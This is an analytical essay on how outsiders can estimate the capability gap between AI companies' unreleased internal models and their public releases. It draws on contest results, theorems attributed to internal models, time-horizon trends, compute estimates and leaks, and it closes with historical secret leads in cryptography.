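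| Released model | Date | Days after 19 July 2025 | Result on the 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok-4, with outsiders' software | On sale before the contest | None | 5 of 6 solved |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, public version | 1 August 2025 | 13 | Bronze level |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, with a very large search | 27 November 2025 | 131 | 5 of 6 solved |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 4 December 2025 | 138 | No score given |
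| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 12 February 2026 | 208 | Gold level |

The interval most naturally ends with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that it had fully solved five of the problems, with mathematical experts assessing the proofs. DeepSeek published the weights, and Willison (2025) covered the release on 27 November. It was apparently the first released model to reach gold level without software from anyone else, which makes the interval 131 days.

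Google's own subscribers may have waited longer for gold-level performance. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) described the December version as building on the gold-medal variants but did not give its olympiad score. Google claimed gold-level performance for the upgraded version in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, 206 days after its original announcement.

One could also argue that the public did not have to wait at all. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, wrote software that makes a model check and correct its own work. The model drafts a solution and improves it. Then, under different instructions, the same model grades the solution strictly, lists the errors and fixes them. The software accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times. Using this software, Gemini 2.5 Pro,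 Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were on sale before the contest.

In an earlier independent evaluation, the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, and the other two scored 21.4% and 38.1%. One reason Gemini did better with rounds of corrections is that it could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning at a time, too few for a typical olympiad problem, and each round gave it another 32,768. OpenAI's experimental model scored 35 points, or 83.3% of the total. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore about 52 percentage points when Gemini chose the best of 32 solutions, and zero when Gemini corrected its solutions in rounds.

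The 131 days measure how long it took before anyone could download a model that, with enough computing power, wrote five correct proofs. They do not measure OpenAI's release lag, because OpenAI had its model before 19 July and the downloadable model came from DeepSeek. They also overstate how far DeepSeek was behind OpenAI if DeepSeek had its model for some time before releasing it. By the time of that release, the problems had been public for four months, so solutions could have entered the model's training data. Huang and Yang acknowledge the same possibility for GPT-5, which came out after the contest.

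DeepSeekMath-V2 is also specialized for writing proofs, whereas OpenAI described its model as a general one. The public probably waited more than 131 days for a model as good as OpenAI's at everything else.

Converting the interval into a general lead would add to these uncertainties. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, so an interval of 131 days would correspond to a horizon about twice as long, and one of 208 days to a horizon nearly three times as long. Using Huang and Yang's software as the end point would leave no lead. There is also no reason to assume that models improved at olympiad mathematics as quickly as they did at software tasks.

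### The 2025 programming finals

On 17 September 2025, OpenAI and Google announced results from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams have five hours to write programs that solve twelve problems. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, one more than the best human team. It had the same time limit as the teams and submitted its programs to the same judge, according to an OpenAI post on X that VentureBeat quoted.

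OpenAI's system combined GPT-5, released in August, with an unreleased experimental reasoning model. In the statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved eleven of the problems and that the experimental model had solved only the hardest one, on the system's ninth submission. The experimental model also chose which programs to submit, so GPT-5 might have done slightly worse by itself. Even so, the result is better evidence of the public model's strength than of the internal model's lead.

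Google's advanced version of Deep Think solved ten problems, which would have put it in second place among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025). One of the ten was a problem that no human team solved. Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, wrote that subscribers already had a "lightweight version" of the model. There was an access gap between Google's two versions, but a rival's released model had solved more problems than Google's internal one.

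### Theorems from unreleased models

By the autumn of 2026, unreleased models were solving problems that no human had solved. On 6 October, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical papers that it attributed to an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 188 of the papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and related fields.

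One result concerned the discrete Fourier transform, a calculation that turns n samples of a signal into the frequencies it contains. The fast Fourier transform, the usual method since 1965, takes a number of steps proportional to n log n. OpenAI's model found an algorithm that needs very slightly fewer. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, stressed that the new algorithm is faster only in a very theoretical sense.

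On 24 November, OpenAI proved how far the improvement can go. The proof applies to linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers that are already available. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, gives the minimum number of steps as

n × √(log n)

up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. For a million samples, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5. The formula ignores constant factors, however, so it does not mean that a phone could process sound four times faster. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and an outsider rebuilt and rechecked it.

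The October and November results came seven weeks apart, but they do not show how much OpenAI's models improved in that time. The company could have used a stronger model in November or run the same one for longer.

Between the two Fourier results, Anthropic's model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had published millions of lines of Lean code with the announcement. According to Mills, Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. It is unclear whether this was the November model in Kaplan's charts.

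On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if one can be stretched and bent into the other without tearing. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere can be turned into the ordinary sphere smoothly, without creating creases. The model constructed a counterexample, known as an exotic sphere. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) explains that mathematicians had already settled the three-dimensional version and the four-dimensional version that ignores smoothness.

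The release contained six papers totaling about 465 pages, according to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026). It also included a Lean proof that takes a different route from the accompanying paper. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reported that the Lean checker accepted the central theorem, which establishes that an exotic sphere exists. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, which the Lean proof does not cover.

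| Result | Announced | Status of the model | Released model that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, OpenAI: 35 of 42 points | 19 July 2025 | Not for release for "many months" | DeepSeekMath-V2, after 131 days |
| Olympiad, Google: 35 of 42 points | 21 July 2025 | Testers first, subscribers later | DeepSeekMath-V2, after 129 days |
| ICPC, OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems | 17 September 2025 | Partly GPT-5, partly experimental | GPT-5 solved 11; no date for all 12 |
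| ICPC, Google: 10 of 12 problems | 17 September 2025 | Weaker version already on sale | GPT-5, already on sale |
| Fourier transform | 6 October and 24 November 2026 | Internal | No fair retest |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | Internal research version | No fair retest |
| Smooth Poincaré conjecture | 4 December 2026 | Internal | No fair retest |

The theorems can't be used to date when a public model becomes as strong as the internal one, because publishing a proof spoils the problem as a test. A model released later may have learned the proof from its training data. Measuring the delay would require other unsolved problems of similar difficulty, and nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is.

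### What can make a result misleading

Computing power can account for much of a surprising score. DeepSeek's search began with 64 proofs of a problem, and the model checked each one 64 times. In every later round, the model took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight criticisms from the checks, and wrote 512 new versions. After the maximum of 16 rounds, it would have written more than 8,000 proofs of a single problem. If it checked each of those 64 times, it would have made over half a million checks. Anyone may download DeepSeekMath-V2, but few people could afford to run it this way.

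Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Deep Think's score on a set of hard olympiad-style problems rose with the computing power it received per question, reaching up to 90%. If a company announces only its best score, that score may depend on more computing power than customers will ever get.

Repeated attempts also help, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a checker can pick out the one that worked. If a model has a probability p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

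1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. The published proof is as correct as if the model had found it on the first attempt, but the model would be of little use for work in which nobody can recognise the right answer. OpenAI's system needed nine submissions to solve the hardest ICPC problem, and the contest's judge told it when it was wrong.

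It can also be hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the people using it. Google's 2024 olympiad system, which won silver, needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and took two to three days. The 2025 system read the original problems and finished within the time limit, but its instructions included general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Alpöge, an expert in number theory, said he discovered his proof "working with Claude". The result shows what he and the model could do together, which may be much more than the model could do alone. A dispute over credit followed OpenAI's announcement in September that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

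A score does not show how specialised a model's training was. Google gave its olympiad model extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data and a collection of high-quality solutions to consult. DeepSeek trained its model on 17,503 contest problems, using a second model to grade the proofs. OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC and presented its olympiad result as part of its general research. If so, its results are better evidence of ability outside contests than Google's or DeepSeek's, but outsiders have only the company's description to rely on.

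Selection is the hardest of these problems to correct for, because companies are free to publish only their successes. OpenAI tried the olympiad problems unofficially, so it could have kept quiet about a bad score, whereas Google's official graders would have known about one. OpenAI's mathematics collection groups related papers into numbered families, and the Poincaré papers are family 381. That number gives some idea of how many problems its models have solved, but not how many they attempted. They would have solved nearly all of the open problems if they had tried 400, but only about 1% if they had tried 40,000.

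### A minimum for one kind of ability

None of these complications makes a correct proof less correct. Whatever budget, guidance and number of attempts the company used, it had a system that could produce the result. On that task,

best internal ability ≥ ability needed for the published result

A company's internal capability can be much greater than an announced result shows. The company may have a stronger model that it has not mentioned, or the same model may be able to solve harder problems. The company also had at least the announced capability from the day the model first succeeded, before the announcement.

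Outsiders can infer almost nothing about a developer's internal models from the lack of an announcement. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both proved in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. If only one of them had published, outsiders might have concluded that the other was behind.

Harder results imply a higher minimum level of ability in the model that produced them. There is no standard measure of a new theorem's difficulty, so the best available guide is what experts expected beforehand. OpenAI's release of 24 November also settled how fast two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied, proving that the number of steps required grows roughly as n^(9/4). Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was more shocked that an AI could prove any lower bound above n² than by the answer itself. He had not expected such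 a proof to be much easier than showing that P and NP differ. His reaction is strong evidence that OpenAI's internal model was exceptional at this kind of mathematics.

The olympiad medal is much weaker evidence about other work. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* examined the public version of Google's olympiad model and found that it could be a helpful research assistant, with good background knowledge and precise calculation, but that it showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations. The medal was therefore an incomplete guide even within mathematics. It is a worse guide to other fields, because proofs are unusually easy to check and METR found internal agents strongest on easily checked work.

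A showpiece result can also exaggerate how suddenly a model has improved. Suppose a new model raises the chance of proving a theorem from 0.1% to 1% per attempt. Over 300 attempts, the chance of at least one proof rises from about 26% to 95%. Outsiders would see a famous problem solved, although the model still fails in 99 of 100 attempts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore consistent with Anthropic's own general index, on which its best internal model was only two to three months ahead of its best released model in the same month.

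### Knowing about a model without being able to use it

An announcement narrows the knowledge gap immediately. After 19 July 2025, the public knew that OpenAI had a model capable of winning olympiad gold, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not release one for "many months". The access gap stayed the same because customers could not use the model on their own problems. Google shared its gold-medal version with a few mathematicians, which narrowed the access gap only for them.

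Outsiders can use a published proof, and if it is written in Lean, they can check it without trusting the company. But they get answers only to the questions the company chose to ask, so a mathematician elsewhere who builds on OpenAI's exotic sphere cannot ask the same model about a different conjecture. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can put new questions to their own companies' models, and that access may matter more than any single theorem if the models are also good at AI research.

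Developers' choice of which results to announce also limits what outsiders learn. Proving a famous theorem brings prestige, helps with recruitment and gives competitors little direct help. A developer whose internal model found a cheaper way to train its successor would have a reason to say nothing. Mathematical announcements may therefore continue to reveal strong models while the results most relevant to the companies' lead remain private. Accidents can also reveal models. Mills listed the Hugging Face attack alongside the Riemann proof as a public display of what unreleased models could do, but OpenAI had not planned the display at Hugging Face.

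## How outsiders estimate what an unreleased model can do

A published theorem proved by an unreleased model shows the least that the model can do in mathematics, but months can pass between such results. Outsiders have to infer a broader or more current estimate from public test results, release dates, data centres, prices and gossip.

### Finding the lag

The most common method is to extend the trend in released models' capabilities forward by the release lag, the time between a model's first use by staff and its release. Analysts estimate this lag from earlier models, whose system cards sometimes mention when staff began using them. Outsiders learned this way that OpenAI had used GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The analyst then assumes that today's unreleased model will wait about as long and that staff already have something close to the final version. Either assumption can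 be wrong, and many system cards give no dates.

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data covers few events, is another clue, because pretraining must have continued at least until then. But a recent cutoff doesn't prove that the base model is new, because a developer can also update an old one with newer text. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov argues that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both do this.

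METR's assessment of Anthropic gave outsiders better data, a chart that dates each internal model by when most employees could use it. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026) uses the chart to calculate the daily gap between internal and released models from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's index, or 5.4 allowing for the period when Fable was unavailable. At a rate of 29 points a year, 5 points is about two months of progress. The gap on a particular day can be far from the average, and in mid-July it was only about 1.5 points.

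Brinton could subtract the scores because they all came from Anthropic's index. Subtracting a public score on Epoch AI's index from an internal score on Anthropic's index would not work because too little data links the two scales, according to the notes page *Epoch AI*.

The chart does not name the internal models, so readers have had to guess. dprkay guessed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were variants of public models with the same dates, and placed Model 4 in the Mythos family because of its timing and high score. These guesses are plausible, but matching dates are weak evidence that two models have the same base model.

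### A worked estimate

Kinniment and colleagues put the longest public time horizon in November 2026 at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. For a model L months ahead, the estimate is

internal horizon = 27 hours × 2^(L/3.6)

The table applies three lags and then varies the inputs by the amounts that ErnestScribbler found in the reanalysis of METR's data.

| Lag | Estimated horizon | Doubling time 10% shorter or longer | Starting figure wrong by a factor of 2.3 |
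|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33 hours | 32–33 hours | 14–75 hours |
| 3 months | 48 hours | 46–51 hours | 21–111 hours |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 77–97 hours | 37–197 hours |

The central estimates range from 33 to 86 hours of skilled human work. In November, Anthropic's best internal model was two to three months ahead by the company's own index. That lead would suggest a horizon of about 40 to 48 hours.

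The starting figure adds more uncertainty to the estimate than the lag does. Changing the lag from one month to six multiplies the estimate by 2.6, while the possible error in the human completion times spans a more than fivefold range. ErnestScribbler also noted that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, though this could not be tested with the available data.

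The measured time horizon depends heavily on the tasks used. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models would have reached nearly 70 hours by November, but METR's new tasks gave 27 hours. Extrapolating from the February figure would therefore have given public models a longer horizon than the table gives for an internal model three months ahead.

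### When tests no longer separate strong models

The 95% confidence interval for the task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at nearly every task in the test. With so few failures, that length is hard to estimate, and a much stronger model can get almost the same score. METR warned in early 2026 that even its expanded task set was nearly saturated. An insider who ran both the internal and public models on such a test might find no difference.

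Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Testing an 86-hour horizon properly would require tasks of 100 hours or more. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take at least 10,000 hours, or about five working years for one person.

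### When the trend changes

Forecasters have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning could bring time horizons to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later she called that forecast much too conservative. METR measured 27 hours in November, close to her original median, but the tasks had changed, so the comparison is only rough.

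An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in March 2025, the best models could do tasks of about an hour. Extending that figure at the older doubling time of seven months would have given about 7 hours in November 2026. Over a three-month lag, the same error would only lower the estimate of an internal model's horizon from 1.8 to 1.3 times the public one.

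Even when the lag is short, outsiders' estimates can miss a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its public index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were emerging. Developers see the results of a new training method before anyone else, so the public trend is least reliable just after they find one. The cause can be hard to identify even afterwards. dprkay found that Anthropic's scores fitted a one-off jump with Mythos combined with growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

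Forecasters can check a method by hiding recent results and trying to predict them from older ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. This check can show which method works best on released models, but not whether unreleased ones follow the same trend.

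### From time horizons to real work

Even an accurate horizon would not show how much useful work an internal model does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from general index scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam's extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That estimate therefore works out to about 12 minutes.

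Part of that difference comes from the extrapolation. If β is 1 in METR's curve, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about 7 hours at 80%, far below Naam's 26.7 hours. That is still more than 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the remaining difference may come from staff giving models tasks that no one could complete, an objection that Naam discusses.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six public models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. An internal model with a 48-hour time horizon could therefore still be a poor substitute for someone hired for a week.

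### Chips, power and training computing

Outsiders can also estimate how much computing power a company could have used to train a model. The basic formula is

operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Outsiders can use satellite images, building permits and power contracts to estimate how much electricity a data centre can draw, then divide that by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision and needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A 35-megawatt site could therefore hold about 25,000 of them. Running at 40% of capacity for twelve weeks, those chips would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations.

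A company's chip supply shows what it could have trained, but the company may have divided the chips among several models or used most of them to serve customers.

Another method works back from the price of a released model. The analyst subtracts an assumed profit margin to get the cost of producing a token, then estimates how many weights the model uses for each token. A common rule of thumb gives

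training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Nesov estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 650 billion weights per token and trained on 120 tokens for each of those weights, or 78 trillion tokens in total. That training would take about 3 × 10^26 operations.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that public estimates had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some models had used far less. backslashN noted that the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning.

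Nesov then lowered the estimate to about 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, which by the same formula gives about 7 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the earlier figure. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic used its chips very efficiently when serving customers. If it used them less efficiently, a smaller model could cost as much to run, and Nesov had overestimated the model's size from its price.

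The estimated hardware fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because Nesov switched from assuming 8-bit arithmetic to assuming 16-bit, which these chips perform about half as fast. An estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of four in operations but only two in chips.

Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, and Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Those are Anthropic's strongest models and matter most here, so the disclosure does not show how far outsiders were wrong about them.

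Outsiders can overestimate the computing behind a model without overestimating its abilities. Customers could test the Opus models for themselves, so the models' abilities were not in doubt. Outsiders had underestimated how much ability Anthropic got from each computing operation. The same mistake could lead them to overlook an unreleased model, because they would expect it to need a larger data centre than it does.

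McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images. Estimates for models that don't exist yet are also uncertain. Nesov now expects the pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10^27.

### Leaks, staff remarks and traces in products

A leaked document can describe a model directly. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement that revealed the existence of Mythos and its high running cost two weeks before the official announcement. But a leaked draft shows only what the company planned to say when the draft was written, and the company may later change or cancel the model.

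Remarks by staff are harder to interpret. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage "while it wasn't generally available". In the same post, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Sottiaux added that higher productivity had moved some plans forward by six months. That figure describes a product schedule, not a release lag or a capability gap, and Sottiaux had a new product to promote. Still, the past tense suggests that general access had begun by 5 September.

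Several reports of a rumour may have a single origin. Mills's article on unreleased models drew on more than two dozen sources, and Parekh (2026) repeated her account the next day in *AI*, a newsletter post. Counting both would count the same interviews twice. Private gossip is even harder to trace. Shlegeris often hears about one company from friends at another, who may have heard it from the same person.

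Job advertisements and code in products mostly reveal developers' plans. An advertisement for engineers to manage larger training runs suggests that a company intends to build a bigger model, and a new model name in an app's code suggests that its developer is preparing a launch. Neither shows how well the model works. OpenAI's reported cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that even advanced plans can be abandoned.

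Outsiders can sometimes test an unreleased model without knowing what it is. In April 2024, an unidentified model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on a website where users compare chatbots, and many people guessed that it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Two similarly named models followed in May, and OpenAI later confirmed that one of the two was a version of GPT-4o. Users had been able to judge its answers, but they could not tell how large it was or how it fit into OpenAI's plans.

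### The Q* rumours

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had warned the board in a letter about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Some staff connected the warning with a project called Q*, in which a model could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received one.

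Many outsiders guessed from the name Q* that OpenAI had combined a language model with a search through possible solutions, much as game-playing programs search through moves. In reinforcement learning, Q usually stands for the value of an action, and A* is a well-known search algorithm.

In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September. If o1 came from that project, as Shlegeris assumes, the rumours were right about the subject and broadly right about the method. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved about one problem in eight, while o1 scored 83.3%. People who dismissed Q* because school mathematics is easy overlooked how quickly the method could improve.

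The alarm was at best premature, since OpenAI sold o1 to ordinary subscribers ten months later. OpenAI's description of o1 also didn't match the guesses about search. It described a model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, not a program that explores a tree of solutions.

Someone who took the rumours seriously in November 2023 had reason to expect faster progress, which extrapolating the public trend would have missed. But the rumours gave no reliable way to estimate a score or a release date.

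### Distilled products and their sources

A small, cheap model that performs surprisingly well may have been trained to imitate a larger unreleased one, a technique called distillation. Analysts compare the small model with earlier models of similar price and speed, then consider whether distillation could explain the improvement. Nesov suggests, for example, that Anthropic may have improved Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the base model behind Mythos 5.

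This reasoning assumes that the teacher is stronger than the student. Reinforcement learning after distillation can make the student stronger than its teacher, and better training data could explain the improvement without any hidden model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did have a much larger teacher, Behemoth, but that model was disappointing.

Distillation also complicates comparisons between companies. Shlegeris thinks open-weight developers have probably trained their models on large amounts of other models' output. If so, the gap in scores understates how far their own training methods lag behind.

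### When researchers stop publishing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from the lack of published papers that American research on nuclear fission had become secret. AI companies have also kept important results to themselves. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them in 2022. These laws describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text.

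How much silence reveals depends on how often a company would be silent anyway:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if breakthrough) / P(silence if none)

Silence from an AI company is weak evidence that it has made a breakthrough, because AI companies now keep so many methods secret for commercial reasons. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a company has made a breakthrough, and the company would certainly hide one. If the company normally publishes nine out of ten ordinary results, silence raises the chance to about 71%. If it keeps nine out of ten secret, silence raises the chance only to about 22%.

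Outsiders learn more from a redaction when they are told about it. The redactions that METR disclosed show that Anthropic considers some of its unpublished methods or results valuable to competitors, but not which ones or how valuable.

### Forecasts of internal capability

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates how much AI is speeding up a leading company's research, then infers what skills its internal models would need to produce that speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) began with METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8).

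The group already had a computer model that simulates many possible paths of AI progress under different assumptions. The group kept only the paths in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median remaining path, AI had by September matched the median human researcher's research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. The paths the group kept therefore came from the extreme end of a forecast that had just underestimated the speed-up. The group looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion.

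The estimate also seems hard to reconcile with METR's November test of public models, in which staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Internal models may have much better judgement than public ones, or they may speed up research without it. METR's estimate of the speed-up could also be too high. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

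## Secret leads in cryptography and defence

Governments have declassified some older technical secrets, and some of the people who kept them have told their stories, so historians can check how far ahead the insiders were. The insiders' lead, measured in years, is the capability gap, and it lasted until outsiders could do the same thing. The secret itself sometimes lasted decades longer, until outsiders learned that insiders had done it first.

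### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces struggled to manage huge quantities of keys in the 1960s, but everyone thought this was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone about a way to protect phone calls. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line, so an eavesdropper hears nothing useful, and then subtracts the same noise. The caller and the receiver need no shared secret, because the receiver takes part in the scrambling.

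In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares Ellis's idea to a padlock. Bob hands out open padlocks and keeps the only key, so anyone can lock a box for him but only he can open it. Ellis proved in a January 1970 report marked SECRET that a mathematical padlock could exist, but he did not know how to make one.

Clifford Cocks found a way in 1973, overnight, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. In the method that Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, described, the receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns a message, written as a number C, into

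D = C^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With P = 5 and Q = 7, for example, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. Anyone who knows P and Q can easily turn 18 back into 2. An eavesdropper would first have to split N into its two primes, which is easy for 35 but very hard for a number hundreds of digits long.

Their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key in public. They choose secret numbers a and b, and send each other x^a and x^b, calculated using arithmetic that is hard to reverse. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, so both end up with x^(ab). Williamson did not write this up until August 1976, some time after he thought of it. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) admitted that one reason for the delay was that he had "come to doubt the whole theory"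 because he could not prove it was secure.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University suggested public-key cryptography in June 1976 and published the same key exchange as Williamson's in November. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ was therefore about six and a half years ahead on the idea and nearly three and a half years ahead on the first workable method. Its lead on key exchange was only three months if counted from Williamson's report.

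The secret lasted another twenty years. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks explained that GCHQ had shared his method with allied agencies but had not used it, because it needed special hardware and would have been too slow and expensive. Rumours spread, and academics asked him awkward questions. GCHQ declassified the work in 1997, when Cocks was about to give a public talk on a related subject. The cryptographer Matt Blaze wrote that day, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), that he had occasionally heard intelligence people use GCHQ's name for the idea, "non-secret encryption". Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the idea in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

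### Differential cryptanalysis

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed at IBM for banks and other civilian users. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each using part of the key. Its security depends on eight small lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM published the tables but not the reasons for their design, so many people suspected a hidden weakness in them.

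In fact, IBM was hiding a method of attack. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has two messages encrypted that differ in a known way, then follows the difference through the rounds. DES combines message bits with key bits by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. For two message bits a and b and a key bit k,

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker can predict how a difference will probably change without knowing the key. If the prediction holds almost to the end of the encryption, the attacker can begin to work out the key from the encrypted messages.

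Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained that IBM's design team, to which he had belonged, knew this method by 1974. The team chose S-boxes that made every useful prediction unlikely to hold. The attacker's best one survives two rounds with a probability of 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. It has to survive twelve rounds, which means succeeding six times in a row, so the attacker needs about

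234^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^14

messages of their own choosing, all encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key. Coppersmith considered this infeasible.

Explaining the S-boxes would have revealed the method. After discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept both the explanation and the method secret, because the method worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries.

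Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the method in 1988. Their first published version, presented in 1990 in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, could break up to 15 of DES's 16 rounds faster than trying every key. Insiders had therefore been 14 to 16 years ahead. Coppersmith told them about IBM's earlier work shortly before their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), went to press, and they made it public in the preface. They wrote that they had asked him whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team had known, and that he refused to answer.

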